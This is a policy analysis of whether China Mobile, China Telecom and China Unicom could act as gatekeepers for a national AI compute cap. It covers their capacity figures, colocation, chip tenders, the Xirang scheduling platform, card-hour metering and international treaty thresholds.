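# China's state telecom operators as gatekeepers of public AI compute

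## What a compute cap would require and who the three carriers are

China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom are the state-controlled telecom operators that run most of China's phone and internet networks. They have also become large suppliers of compute, the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. The three carriers build AI data centres, house other firms' machines, lay the links between sites and run software that sends computing jobs to sites with spare capacity.

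If China accepted a compute cap (a binding limit on the AI compute a country may hold or use), someone would have to decide how much each Chinese developer gets. Would the carriers administer those shares for private developers, and if so, at what price and in what order of priority?

China has no compute cap in force, and no known Chinese document assigns the carriers to divide one. In September 2026, Washington and Beijing set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to official statements quoted by ChinaTechNews.com (2026) in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. In November, the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Neither commitment, as reported, limits compute. Salib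 (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will refuse any deal on the pace of AI that keeps it permanently in second place. If he is right, any cap Beijing signed would probably leave Chinese developers enough compute to be worth dividing.

### Units of compute

Chinese policy defines compute broadly. The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, which the industry and telecom ministry (MIIT) issued with five other bodies in 2023, counts network carrying capacity and data storage as parts of compute, along with processing. The plan separates general-purpose computing, supercomputing and "intelligent" computing, the official term for capacity built on AI chips. It set a national target of more than 300 EFLOPS by 2025, with 35% of that intelligent.

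One EFLOPS is a quintillion (10^18) arithmetic operations per second, or 1,000 PFLOPS. Such figures mean little without the number format, because a chip does more operations per second with shorter, less precise numbers. In the common 16-bit format, FP16, Nvidia's H100 chip is rated at 989 trillion operations per second, so one PFLOPS at FP16 is roughly the rated speed of one H100. This conversion is useful for Chinese capacity figures that state their format, but many don't.

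All of these are rates. Proposals to limit AI training mostly use the total number of operations in one training run instead, usually written FLOP without the "per second". A cluster rated at 1 EFLOPS and running at half its rated speed performs 10^24 operations in about 23 days. A cluster one-tenth the size takes about 230 days. A limit on total operations therefore doesn't restrict how many machines a firm may own, and a limit on machines slows a large training run without forbidding it.

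The difference also determines what a capped share, the part of a national cap assigned to one firm or user, would be. If the cap were on the rate of computation, a share would be a set of machines or reserved time on them. If the cap were on total operations, a share would be a fixed number of operations, and someone would have to count them as they were used.

### What a cap would oblige a state to do

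*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that wants to halt the race to superhuman AI. The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. A developer planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors in the data centre. These limits are low enough that they would have banned the training run for V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which by the paper's estimate used about 3×10^24 FLOP.

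To prevent secret training, the draft also limits the rate of computation. Any linked group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s must sit in a facility that the state has declared. This threshold is based on training time. At half their rated speed in an 8-bit format, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

Governments would do most of the work within their own countries. Each would have 120 days to find every cluster above the threshold, move it into a declared facility and submit a register of chip types, quantities, locations and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would monitor chip use, partly through workload declarations from site operators, and chips whose use they could not verify would have to be switched off.

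The state could enforce a compute cap without owning the chips. Large private data centres could stay where they are, under monitoring. Owners of smaller clusters might have to find a larger facility to host their chips, which they would then use remotely.

The draft treaty sets the same ceiling on each training run for every developer. Its articles on training, chip consolidation, chip production and chip use set no total for any country and name no body to divide one. The closest it comes to rationing is a clause that lets the treaty's Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, limit the world's annual production of AI chips. If the council used that power, new chips would become scarce and some Chinese authority would have to choose who got them, but the draft does not address that choice.

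Other proposals have the same gap. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight of them. Among these is *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan with much looser numbers:

| Proposal | Prohibited above | Licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' draft | 10^24 FLOP per training run | 10^22 FLOP per run; clusters of more than 16 H100s |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP; 10^19 operations per second (10 EFLOPS) | 10^25 FLOP; 10^17 operations per second (100 PFLOPS) |

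Even the 2023 draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* uses "cap" to mean a ban on developing AI systems above a threshold. For shares to be capped, negotiators would also have to write national totals into an agreement, or Beijing would have to choose to ration whatever monitored capacity the agreement left it.

A cap might leave a good deal of ordinary business unaffected. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on Scher and colleagues' design, would let people keep running existing AI systems because it treats them as not catastrophically dangerous. Under that version, the carriers could keep selling tokens, the small units of text or other data that a model processes, and the dispute over shares would be about training.

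Koopmanschap and Barten treat the question of who would run the domestic side of a compute cap as a separate line of research. *A Narrow Path* gives the job to independent national regulators, but *Local detours on a narrow path*, a critique of the plan, objects that China's political system does not aspire to regulatory independence. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that several Chinese ministries have a stake in advanced AI but no body is clearly empowered to evaluate its risks. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), on-chip meters good enough for a treaty do not yet exist. An early regime would therefore rely heavily on data-centre operators, including China's carriers, which already keep records of who uses what.

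### The carriers and the bodies above them

China Mobile is the biggest of the three. China Mobile's *Interim Report 2026* (2026) gives revenue of 538 billion yuan for the first half of the year, 457,000 employees and just over a billion mobile customers. The company's shares trade in Hong Kong and Shanghai, but its state-owned parent, China Mobile Communications Group, held about 68.67% of them at the end of June. Outside investors therefore cannot outvote the parent on ordinary business. China Telecom and China Unicom are also listed companies under state-owned groups.

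Computing and AI services are now a substantial business for China Mobile, bringing in 22.6% of the revenue from its principal businesses. The company reports 112,700 PFLOPS (FP16) of AI capacity, counting both what it owns and what it rents. This year it set up an Office of Computing Power to centralize planning and scheduling. The office manages the company's own resources and has no known authority over anyone else's.

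Authority over compute policy is spread across several central bodies:

- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning commission, steers where the national network grows and on what terms.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates telecoms and writes the technical and market rules for linking compute, including how to measure, price and trade it.
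- The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) supervises centrally owned firms on the state's behalf, the carriers' parent groups among them. It was one of the six issuers of the 2023 action plan.
- The National Data Administration, which sits under the NDRC, is building the national platform for monitoring and scheduling compute.

Given that division of labour, a decision about who gets how much compute would more naturally start in the NDRC or MIIT than in a carrier's head office, though no known rule settles this. Through SASAC, the state can also instruct the carriers as their owner, which it cannot do with a private cloud company.

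Beijing has used state firms like this before. *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda, 2025) describes how the central government ordered long-distance power lines from the west to the coast, left state-owned enterprises to bear the costs and compelled eastern provinces to take the electricity whatever the local price. One of the lines ran 1,287 miles and took less than three years to build. The paper selects well-documented cases tied to national strategy, so they are not a representative sample of such projects. The power lines are also weak evidence of how state companies would divide a fixed quantity among firms that all want more, because that is a different job from building infrastructure.

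### From "East Data, West Computing" to public compute

The power lines have a close counterpart in computing. In 2022 the government launched "East Data, West Computing", a project to shift data-centre work from the crowded, expensive east to western regions with spare land and energy. Four of its eight hub areas are near the big centres of demand: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, the Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao area and Chengdu-Chongqing. The other four are in Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia.

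A December 2023 policy, issued under an NDRC document number, widened the aim from placing data centres to connecting them in a national integrated computing power network (the "national computing network"). The programme aims to make compute in many places and under many owners visible and schedulable together. China's plan for 2026–2030 calls for building out this network. According to People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026), a test platform at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen already monitors about 72% of the country's intelligent computing capacity.

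An operator may be able to see compute capacity without having the authority to direct its use. The same article quotes Zhang Huawei, who manages the product side of China Mobile's scheduling platform, as saying that practice still has to settle how to schedule compute, how to share the benefits and whether the network needs a unified scheduling authority at all. A cap might give that role to China Mobile, but Zhang hopes for market matching and price discovery.

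MIIT's part is a 2025 plan for linking compute across owners, *算力互联互通行动计划*. It aims to connect the "public compute" (公共算力) of China's leading computing firms by 2026 and to reach basic standardised interconnection nationwide by 2028. The plan uses the term throughout without formally defining it, but the meaning is fairly clear from usage. Public compute includes general, intelligent and supercomputing resources, in large clouds or small local sites, under many different owners, so "public" cannot mean state-owned. The term is best read as compute that owners offer to outside users rather than keep for their own work.

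That reading leaves a large gap in a cap. A private company that trains models on its own chips in its own building is not supplying public compute, but its training is exactly what a treaty would be meant to count. Rules for public compute would have to be broadened considerably to cover it.

The interconnection plan also gives the carriers a smaller role than one might expect. It supports them in building a trial "compute internet" and encourages them to add bandwidth. But for trial services that connect customers to schedulable compute, it lists cloud companies, data-centre operators and firms that manage several clouds alongside the carriers. It describes the whole effort as market-led, with government promoting it.

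### Six gatekeeping functions

A gatekeeper here is a party whose consent or action a developer needs to obtain compute. The carriers could be gatekeepers in several ways, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another.

| Function | What the gatekeeper controls | How it could hold a developer back |
|---|---|---|
| Owning | The chips | Refuse to sell or lease time on them |
| Hosting | The building, power and cooling around someone else's chips | Refuse space, or switch off the power |
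| Connecting | Network links to a site and between sites | Refuse, delay or overprice a link |
| Scheduling | The software that matches jobs to machines | Put a job at the back of the queue |
| Metering | The record of how much compute each user consumes | Report that a developer has reached its limit |
| Allocating | The decision on how much each developer may use | Grant a small share, or none |

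A company can do the first five through ordinary business. Allocating a national cap needs state authority, which a carrier might lack even if it owned, hosted and metered a great deal of compute. A ministry with that authority could set every share without owning any chips.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for using such companies in regulation. It argues that compute providers can act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks do in controlling money laundering. Providers would secure models against theft, keep records of use, verify what customers are doing, and restrict access for customers who break the rules. Much of this is feasible now, because providers already hold billing data and basic data on how their hardware runs. With this data, they could probably distinguish a large training run from everyday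 use of a finished model and estimate how much compute the training took. They could not check finer details, such as what data went into the training, without seeing the customer's code and data.

Of the six functions, this argument concerns metering and the power to refuse that comes with owning or hosting, but not allocating. In Heim and colleagues' scheme, the provider applies limits that a regulator has set, and distribution appears only as something governments could plan better with good usage records. Heim and colleagues also had the United States in mind, particularly a 2023 executive order on AI that has since been revoked.

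Applying the scheme to China's carriers raises a competition problem. China Mobile develops its own AI models under the name Jiutian, so metering compute use would give it detailed usage records on its rivals. Heim and colleagues expect their proposal to do little harm to competition because it would affect only a handful of very large customers, but a national cap tight enough that compute had to be divided among customers would affect many more.

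The paper's argument does not single out telecom operators. The paper counts Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance among the world's largest compute providers, and it argues that the rules should also cover compute that a company runs for itself. A Chinese regulator who followed it closely would put the same duties on those private firms as on the carriers, and would also need someone to check the firms' in-house use. The carriers might be candidates for that job because the state owns them, but the paper's case for using compute providers does not rest on state ownership.

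## How much AI compute the carriers own, rent and host

The carriers' power over private developers under a cap would depend partly on how much of China's compute they control. By their own figures, the three carriers had about 276 EFLOPS of AI capacity at the end of June 2026, or roughly 13% of the national total. This overstates what they own, because it includes other firms' machines. They seem to host a larger share of the country's compute, though that is harder to measure.

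### What each carrier counts

China Mobile has 112.7 EFLOPS of compute, equal to the rated speed of about 114,000 Nvidia H100s, but does not say how much of it is rented. When a lease ends, the machine goes back to its owner, presumably along with any capped share attached to it.

China Telecom's *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) reports more than 118.8 EFLOPS of "self-owned and accessed" compute, of which the company owns 70.8 EFLOPS. The other 48 EFLOPS or so belongs to outside owners, and customers can reach it through Xirang, China Telecom's scheduling platform.

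The definition mattered even more at the end of 2025. Caixin's *China Telecom to Boost AI Spending Amid Capex Cut and Slowing Growth* (2026) put the company's capacity at 46 EFLOPS. In the same week, Ning's *China's Big Three Telcos Shift Spending Focus to Computing Power* gave 91 EFLOPS for self-built and other compute together. Treating the second figure as owned compute would have made China Telecom's own capacity look twice as large as it was. The company then added 24.8 EFLOPS of its own in six months, while its accessed compute grew by only about 3 EFLOPS.

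China Unicom gives the least detail. Its *2026 Interim Results Announcement* (2026) reports more than 45 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity but does not specify whether that includes rented or accessed machines. Its *Annual Report 2025* had already reported 45 EFLOPS for the end of 2025, so either the company added very little in half a year or "more than 45" understates its growth.

| Carrier | End of 2025 (EFLOPS) | End of June 2026 (EFLOPS) | What the figure counts |
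|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 92.5 | 112.7 | Self-built and rented, at FP16 |
| China Telecom, wide count | 91 | over 118.8 | Self-owned and accessed, format not stated |
| China Telecom, own machines | 46 | 70.8 | Proprietary, format not stated |
| China Unicom | 45 | over 45 | Not stated |

### The share of the national total

China had 2,185 EFLOPS of AI compute at FP16 at the end of June 2026, up 177% in a year, according to MIIT figures reported in *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (Zhou and Tang, 2026). The three carriers' wide counts add up to 276.5 EFLOPS (112.7 + 118.8 + 45), or 12.7% of the national total. Excluding the machines China Telecom doesn't own lowers the carriers' total to 228.5 EFLOPS and their share to 10.5%. Excluding China Mobile's rented machines as well would lower both further, by an unknown amount.

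The sum may also count some machines twice. A data-centre owner could lease servers to China Mobile and make the same site reachable through Xirang, and both carriers might then count those servers. The published accounts don't rule this out.

The compute figures may also use different number formats. MIIT and China Mobile say they report in FP16, but the other two carriers don't state a format. If either used 8-bit ratings, which are twice as high for many AI chips, its compute would look twice as large as it should.

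The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compared an earlier MIIT total, 1,882 EFLOPS, with China's computing power in the Top500 list of supercomputers. The ministry's number was more than 6,000 times larger, which some experts took as a sign of a "dark pool" of unreported compute. Much of the gap probably exists because the two figures measure different things. The Top500 covers only machines that their owners choose to submit, and it ranks them on a test in 64-bit arithmetic, which is far slower on most AI chips than FP16.

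Official figures for the national total differ. Hu Jianbo, who directs the National Institute of Data Development, gave 2.4 million PFLOPS (2,400 EFLOPS) for the same date (Internet Info Agency, 2026). The difference between the two official totals, 215 EFLOPS, is nearly twice China Mobile's reported capacity. Using Hu's figure, the carriers' share is 11.5% on the wide count and 9.5% when China Telecom's count includes only its own machines.

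Hu described his figure as 50.9% above the end of 2025, which implies an end-2025 total consistent with the 1.59 million PFLOPS in a National Data Administration report that CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) summarises. Over the same six months, the carriers' combined wide count rose by 21%, from 228.5 to 276.5 EFLOPS, so their share of China's total fell from about 14% to under 12%.

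A cap that Beijing enforced only on the carriers' own machines would miss roughly nine-tenths of the country's AI compute. To reach more of it, the carriers would have to act in another role, most obviously as hosts of other companies' machines.

### Hosting other firms' machines

The hosting business is called colocation, and in China its size is usually measured in standard cabinets, each a rack with 2.5 kW of power.

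Measured by share of the national total, China Unicom is much bigger as a host than as an owner of AI chips. It had more than 1.10 million standard cabinets at the end of 2025, when the country had more than 13.73 million in use, according to GMT8 Press' *By the end of 2025, China's intelligent computing power scale ranks second* (2026). That gave it about 8% of the country's cabinets, but it had less than 3% of the country's AI compute. The comparison is rough because cabinets also hold ordinary servers, and China Unicom owns some of the machines in its cabinets.

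China Telecom instead reports the power of its data centres, which total nearly 8 GW and include 16 campuses at the 100 MW level. If all that power reached servers, it would supply about 3.2 million standard cabinets. Cooling and other equipment use some of it, but even with a quarter deducted, the rest would supply more than a sixth as many cabinets as the whole country had at the end of 2025. China Telecom's own AI chips provide only about 3% of national compute.

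The best evidence for China Mobile is its revenue. In the first half of 2026, it earned 19.0 billion yuan from data centres and 5.3 billion from intelligent computing services. The data centre total includes revenue from AI data centres, which was almost six times its level a year earlier.

In September, China Mobile's general manager, Chen Yangfan, said the company's AI data-centre contracts totalled more than 7 GW, according to Securities Times' *中国移动总经理陈扬帆：适度超前建强算力基础设施，AIDC总签约规模超7GW*. It is unclear from the reported remarks who the other parties are or how much of the 7 GW exists yet, so the figure can't be compared with China Telecom's 8 GW. At least one private cloud company, Alibaba Cloud, is involved in the building programme. Its joint centre with China Mobile broke ground in September in Hami, in the far western region of Xinjiang.

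These figures don't give the carriers' share of the colocation market reliably. China Unicom reports 28.1 billion yuan of data-centre revenue for all of 2025, China Mobile's figure covers half of 2026, and China Telecom's interim announcement gives a growth rate for AI data centres (9.3%) rather than an amount. The companies may also distinguish hosting from cloud services differently. The cabinet and power figures support a weaker claim, that at least two of the carriers host considerably more than they own.

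Geography probably helps the carriers act as gatekeepers. According to Hu, the eight national hub regions hold nearly 90% of China's intelligent computing resources, and China Telecom is concentrating its own supply there. An authority that wanted to inspect or meter AI sites could cover most of the country's capacity by working in those eight regions, where the carriers already run campuses and networks. But a host can measure how much electricity a customer uses without knowing what the customer's chips are computing.

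The carriers also have empty cabinet space, which could matter if a treaty like Scher and colleagues' draft forced owners of small clusters to move their chips into declared facilities. A little over 74% of China Unicom's cabinets were in use in mid-2026, leaving up to 300,000 of its 1.15 million vacant. Nationwide, 71.4% of cabinet space was in use.

Much of that space would be poorly suited to AI chips, however. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kW, four times the allowance of a standard cabinet. At China Telecom, more than half of newly added power is for cabinets above 100 kW. An old server hall would need its power supply and cooling rebuilt before it could hold such equipment. High-power space is scarce, and the carriers' vacancy rates don't show how much of it they have to spare.

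### Clusters and chips

Total capacity is also a poor guide to who can train a large model, because training needs thousands of chips working on one job over very fast links. Machines scattered across a thousand small sites help little. China Mobile runs several clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs (the type of chip most used for AI), 12 regional AI centres and 1,500 small "edge" sites near users, according to China Daily's *China Mobile unveils massive AI infrastructure push* (2026). It is not clear how much of its capacity is in the big clusters.

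China Telecom has four 10,000-GPU clusters, each with a mix of chip types. China Unicom has built 10,000-chip centres but doesn't say how many. Gu and Yang (2026) reported in *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* that 52 facilities nationwide had 10,000 or more AI cards at the end of June, up from 42 six months earlier.

One such cluster is already large by the standards of the stricter treaty proposals. If its 10,000 chips each have a third of an H100's rated speed, together they provide about 3.3 EFLOPS. Running at half that speed, they would perform 10^24 operations in about a week, which is the most Scher and colleagues' draft would allow for a single training run. Under that draft, inspectors would care a great deal about a carrier leasing out a whole cluster for a month.

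The carriers increasingly use Chinese chips. Guang Yang, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, says in Tomás's *China's reported AIDC plan could put telcos at center of AI ecosystem* that Chinese operators have been deploying AI infrastructure based largely on domestic chips. He adds that customers whose software runs on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, need a lot of time and work to move it to Chinese systems.

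New purchases centre on "supernodes", groups of AI chips wired together so tightly that they work much like one large machine. Tighter links can partly make up for weaker individual chips. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) reports that almost every major computing vendor showed a supernode product at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, including Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD. The Chinese manufacturer Sugon exhibited a domestically made cluster of 100,000 cards, ten times the size of the clusters China Telecom reports.

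Two carriers opened large tenders for this equipment in November. According to Caixin's *中国移动、中国电信相继启动大规模超节点集采* (2026), China Mobile is seeking 52,160 cards, about 2.5 times as many as in its first batch, tendered in late September. The two batches total roughly 73,000 cards. China Telecom is seeking an estimated 5,248 servers and related equipment for at most 25.788 billion yuan including tax, or at most about 4.9 million yuan per server with the related equipment included.

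Chinese server makers won the contracts for an earlier, smaller China Mobile purchase, made partly for its centre in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia. Changjiang Computing's share was worth more than 700 million yuan and PowerLeader's almost 300 million.

The carriers also support domestic chips in other ways. China Telecom has invested in Moore Threads and MetaX, two Chinese chip designers. China Mobile has released a commercial design for OISA, its own standard for connecting GPUs to each other. Xirang now supports more than 20 types of chip.

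The variety of chips would complicate any system of capped shares. Two developers could each receive 1 EFLOPS, one on Nvidia chips that its software already uses and the other on an unfamiliar Chinese chip. The second would get less useful work from its share, at least until its engineers had rewritten the code. A regulator could adjust for the difference, but it would need agreed performance tests for each type of chip, and developers would have an incentive to dispute the results.

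### Spending in 2026 and China Mobile's plan for 2027

All three carriers are cutting total capital spending this year while putting more of it into computing.

| Carrier | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Change from 2025 | Computing part |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 136.6 billion yuan | −9.5% | 37.8 billion yuan (28%) |
| China Telecom | 73 billion yuan | −9.2% | about 25.6 billion yuan (35%) |
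| China Unicom | about 50 billion yuan | about −8% | over 17.5 billion yuan (over 35%) |

The carriers' annual plans allocate about 81 billion yuan to computing, nearly a third of their total planned investment. China Mobile's planned computing investment rose the fastest, by 62.4%. China Unicom's computing investment in the first half was more than 80% higher than in the same period of 2025, but its reported capacity hardly changed. New data centres take time to open, so some of that investment may add to the capacity it reports later.

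The price ceiling of China Telecom's November tender is slightly more than the company planned to spend on all computing in 2026. Unless the bids come in far below the ceiling, much of the cost will presumably fall in 2027 or later.

China Mobile plans to spend much more next year. At an industry conference in November, the company said it expected to buy more than 500 billion yuan of goods and services in 2027, including more than 100 billion for computing, according to Eastmoney's *2027年中国移动计划算力投资逾1000亿元* (2026). Caixin's *中国移动：2027年算力投资1000亿元 投入7个吉瓦级数据中心* (2026) calls the 500 billion "investment", but it is probably total procurement, because it is almost four times this year's capital budget and includes more than 100 billion for phones and other devices.

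The computing part may not all be capital spending, since China Mobile also rents machines. If it is all capital spending, the company would be spending more than two and a half times this year's amount.

The chairman, Chen Zhongyue, also promised seven gigawatt-scale computing parks. He said work had begun on three new ones this year and two more would follow next year. (Caixin reports two this year and three next, with the same total.) He expects intelligent computing capacity to double in each of the next two years (Li, 2026, *China Mobile's US$75 billion 2027 procurement plan signals a seismic shift*). Two doublings from the June level would take China Mobile to about 450 EFLOPS, more than all three carriers report today.

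Even if China Mobile doubled its compute every year, its share of the national total wouldn't necessarily rise. MIIT's national total grew to 2.8 times its earlier level in the year to June. China Mobile's share would rise only if growth in the rest of the country slowed. A cap might cause that if it restricted private building more than state building.

### How much of the capacity is in use

China Mobile says that more than 90% of its "in-service" computing resources are in use, and China Telecom reports 94% for intelligent computing. Neither company defines its terms. Yang considers the carriers' AI data centres less well used than those of competitors with Nvidia chips, but he gives no figures.

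These claims are hard to reconcile if they refer to the same thing, because a rival can't do much better than 94%. The most likely explanation is that the carriers measure something narrower than Yang has in mind. "In-service" may leave out machines that the company has installed but not yet opened to users. A carrier may also count a server as used once a customer has leased it, even if its chips sit idle for half the day. The percentages may therefore measure how much capacity the carriers have committed rather than how much the chips are used.

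Press reports in 2025 described newly built AI data centres in China standing idle, but the building boom involved many kinds of owner, so the reports are weak evidence about the carriers. Business has since picked up, with revenue from intelligent computing rising by 130% at China Mobile and 95% at China Telecom in the first half of 2026. The national figure of 71.4% for server cabinet use measures how full the data centres are, so it doesn't show whether the chips inside them are busy.

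The two largest carriers have probably found users for most of the machines they have opened, but those machines probably don't run anywhere near full time. How busy they are would matter a good deal under a cap. If customers have leased nearly everything but use it lightly, a carrier could free up compute by packing jobs more closely together, without buying more chips. If the machines are busy, a new developer's share would have to come from an existing customer or from the supernodes now on order.

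## How compute is registered, matched and metered on the carriers' and the state's platforms

To divide a capped amount of compute, an authority would need to know which machines exist, who is using them and how much each user has consumed. Scheduling platforms already collect some of this information to match customers with machines and send bills.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, describes the process in detail in *算力互联网体系架构研究报告（2025年）* (2026). It divides the handling of a job into four steps: identifying what the job needs, matching it to machines, moving the data and running the job. Registration comes before these steps, and metering and payment come after. MIIT sets out who does what in a construction plan, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案* (2026). Both documents describe a system that was still partly unbuilt in late 2026.

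### One job from request to bill

Suppose a start-up in Shenzhen wants to train a small model on 64 AI chips for three days, and the best match is a private data-centre company in Guizhou.

The data-centre company registers its machines before the start-up asks for any compute. Under MIIT's plan, the company signs up with a regional platform, receives a unique identifier for its compute and files that identifier with the national platform. In a second report, *智能算力服务研究报告（2026年）* (2026), CAICT likens the identifier to a web address. The identifier encodes the compute's owner, location, type and amount, and can point to a city, a server or a single chip.

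Owners can refuse to register, and most seem not to have registered yet. By December 2025, the national platform held 1.02 million identifiers from 136 providers, with 117 EFLOPS between them. CAICT counts more than 7,000 organisations with compute in China, so about 2% of them had joined. Even if all 117 EFLOPS was AI compute, it was about 7% of China's total AI compute at the time.

Owners join mainly to find customers. The manager of an AI data centre in a mountainous part of Hubei says in *湖北搭建国家算力互联互通“立交桥”* (Dai, Wang and Zou, 2026) that customers used to be hard to find and that a link to the national network would make the centre easier to discover. Shanghai's data bureau and communications administration set the terms for joining the city's platforms in *关于征集第一批算力生态合作伙伴的通知* (2026). Suppliers apply and promise to connect their machines, report the type and scale of their compute, and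 provide a stable service, normally for at least a year. MIIT's interconnection plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, calls for rules on how owners leave.

Once the Guizhou company has joined, a gateway at its site reports the state of its machines. Refusing this would probably break the terms of entry, but an owner may be able to register machines without offering all of them for outside jobs. According to CAICT, China Mobile did something like this in Sichuan. It assigned identifiers to its compute in the province, installed gateways to monitor it, and then marked which part other platforms could schedule. The project connected more than 540 PFLOPS and had attracted a little over ten customers.

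Next, the start-up describes its job in a structured file that lists the chips and memory it needs, its preferred location and the software to run. The platform gives the job an ID and searches the identifiers for suitable machines, while another system looks for a network route. A registered reseller, which could be a carrier, a cloud company or the operator of the regional platform, then sends the job out. Neither CAICT nor MIIT explains whether the Guizhou company could turn down this job after listing its machines, which presumably depends on its contract.

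The start-up's data then has to get to Guizhou, which gives the carriers a stronger position. CAICT's category of network operator contains only the three carriers. Cloud companies can sell their own private networks, but they build them on physical lines like the carriers'. A carrier that refused or delayed a connection could therefore hold up a job between two private companies, even if it owned neither site.

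The network can't yet combine scattered machines into a single large training cluster. In January 2026, CAICT said training across several sites was still in short-distance trials. China Telecom and Huawei have tested it over roughly 100 km, with a delay of 1.1 milliseconds. So the scheduler usually assigns a large training job to one site rather than spreading it across the country.

The Guizhou machines run the job and report its progress. Their owner could still physically stop the job by shutting them down. When the job ends, the platform counts the use in card-hours (one AI chip running for one hour) and settles the payment between the two sides. The start-up's bill is for 64 × 72 = 4,608 card-hours.

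### What the meter measures

Card-hours are suitable for billing but poorly suited to capping total operations, because the number of operations in a card-hour depends on the chip's speed and how fully the job uses it. If the 64 chips were H100s running at half their rated FP16 speed, the job would take about 8.2×10^21 operations. At 61% of rated speed, the same 4,608 card-hours would total 10^22 operations, the threshold at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty requires approval from inspectors. On chips a third as fast as an H100, running at half their rated speed, the total would be only 2.7×10^21.

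To count operations, an authority would therefore need to know the card-hours, the chip type, the number format and how heavily each job used the chips. The identifiers supply the chip type. How heavily a job uses the chips is harder to measure, and a customer who wanted a larger share would have a reason to understate it.

Tokens are worse for this purpose. For each token it processes, a language model does roughly two operations per active parameter (a number in the model that it uses for that token), so a token from a model with 100 billion active parameters takes about a hundred times as much computation as one from a model with 1 billion. A regulator also can't learn anything about training from token sales, because they cover only the use of finished models.

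The carriers have begun metering compute from different owners on trial networks. According to CAICT, by January 2026 these networks had connected more than 60 outside suppliers and over 60 EFLOPS, served more than 7 million users and delivered over 16 million card-hours. That is a little over two card-hours per user, so most users were presumably buying small services such as cloud computers rather than training models. The metering works, but it seems to have covered little of the connected capacity. If the 60 EFLOPS was all AI compute at FP16, it was equal to about 61,000 H100s, which could deliver 16 million card-hours in 11 days.

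### Xirang

China Telecom's Xirang is the main commercial example. Tianyi Cloud, the company's cloud arm, sells it to three kinds of customer, according to its product documentation. Compute operators use it to connect machines with different owners, model developers use its training tools, and firms with their own development platforms use it to get more out of the chips they rent.

Xirang is also the basis for platforms that carry other bodies' names. *第八届未来网络发展大会在宁召开* (Tianyi Cloud, 2024) lists city networks, a platform connecting the compute of several centrally owned state firms, and Tianyi Cloud's own public service as based on Xirang. Tianyi Cloud (2024) reported in *2024数字科技生态大会召开* that it had built city networks for Shenzhen, Beijing, Shanghai and Suzhou by the end of that year.

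According to CAICT, which used material from Tianyi Cloud, Shenzhen's city platform draws on more than 130 pools of compute around the country and over 17,000 PFLOPS of AI capacity. Singularity Lab, a start-up from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, used the platform to train a large model on machines in Guizhou. This is close to the hypothetical case above and shows that a private developer can already get training compute this way. But in such a project, the carrier may supply the software while the city decides whom the platform should serve.

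China Telecom says the current version, Xirang 2.0, uses 16 algorithms to schedule compute, networks and models together across its 20-odd types of chip, but doesn't name the algorithms in its results. Two earlier announcements give some idea of their goals. Tianyi Cloud's *通过信通院两项首批算力调度评估* (2023) lists computing efficiency, carbon efficiency, delay and security as factors Xirang could schedule by, and *天翼云算力调度平台通过信通院首批可信算力云服务评估* (2023) adds cost. According to the scheduling platform's documentation, the customer chooses a type of workload, enters its requirements and picks a strategy, and Xirang finds the best match.

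A simple algorithm of this kind gives every suitable site a score:

score = a × price + b × delay + c × carbon emissions

It then sends the job to the site with the lowest score, if that site has enough free chips of the right type. The weights a, b and c express the customer's strategy, so a customer who wants the cheapest compute would have a large a. This formula is an illustration, not Xirang's. Real schedulers have a harder task because prices, loads and network conditions keep changing and the goals conflict. *面向算力网络的智慧调度综述* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, treats the trade-off between conflicting goals as one of the field's main difficulties.

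When there aren't enough machines, the scheduler must also decide which jobs wait. A common method is to minimise total weighted waiting time, w₁T₁ + w₂T₂ + ..., where T is how long each job waits and w is how much that job counts. No customer has priority if all the weights are equal, but if a ministry gave hospital jobs a weight of ten, they would mostly go first.

A capped share would instead limit a firm to a set number of card-hours a year, even when machines were free. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running clusters, supports both priority classes and quotas. A carrier could therefore probably enforce shares on its own platform without much new technology, once somebody with authority had set the limits.

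No priority classes for Xirang are publicly known. CAICT lists task priority first among the things a scheduler should consider and mentions reserving capacity in advance, but it doesn't define classes or say who should set them. The closest thing to a public ranking is an analogy from Zhang Xianghong, who heads a working group on data infrastructure standards. He told Wang and Wu (*China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network*, 2026) that remote surgery uses the equivalent of an emergency lane, while training large models and rendering films can wait in line.

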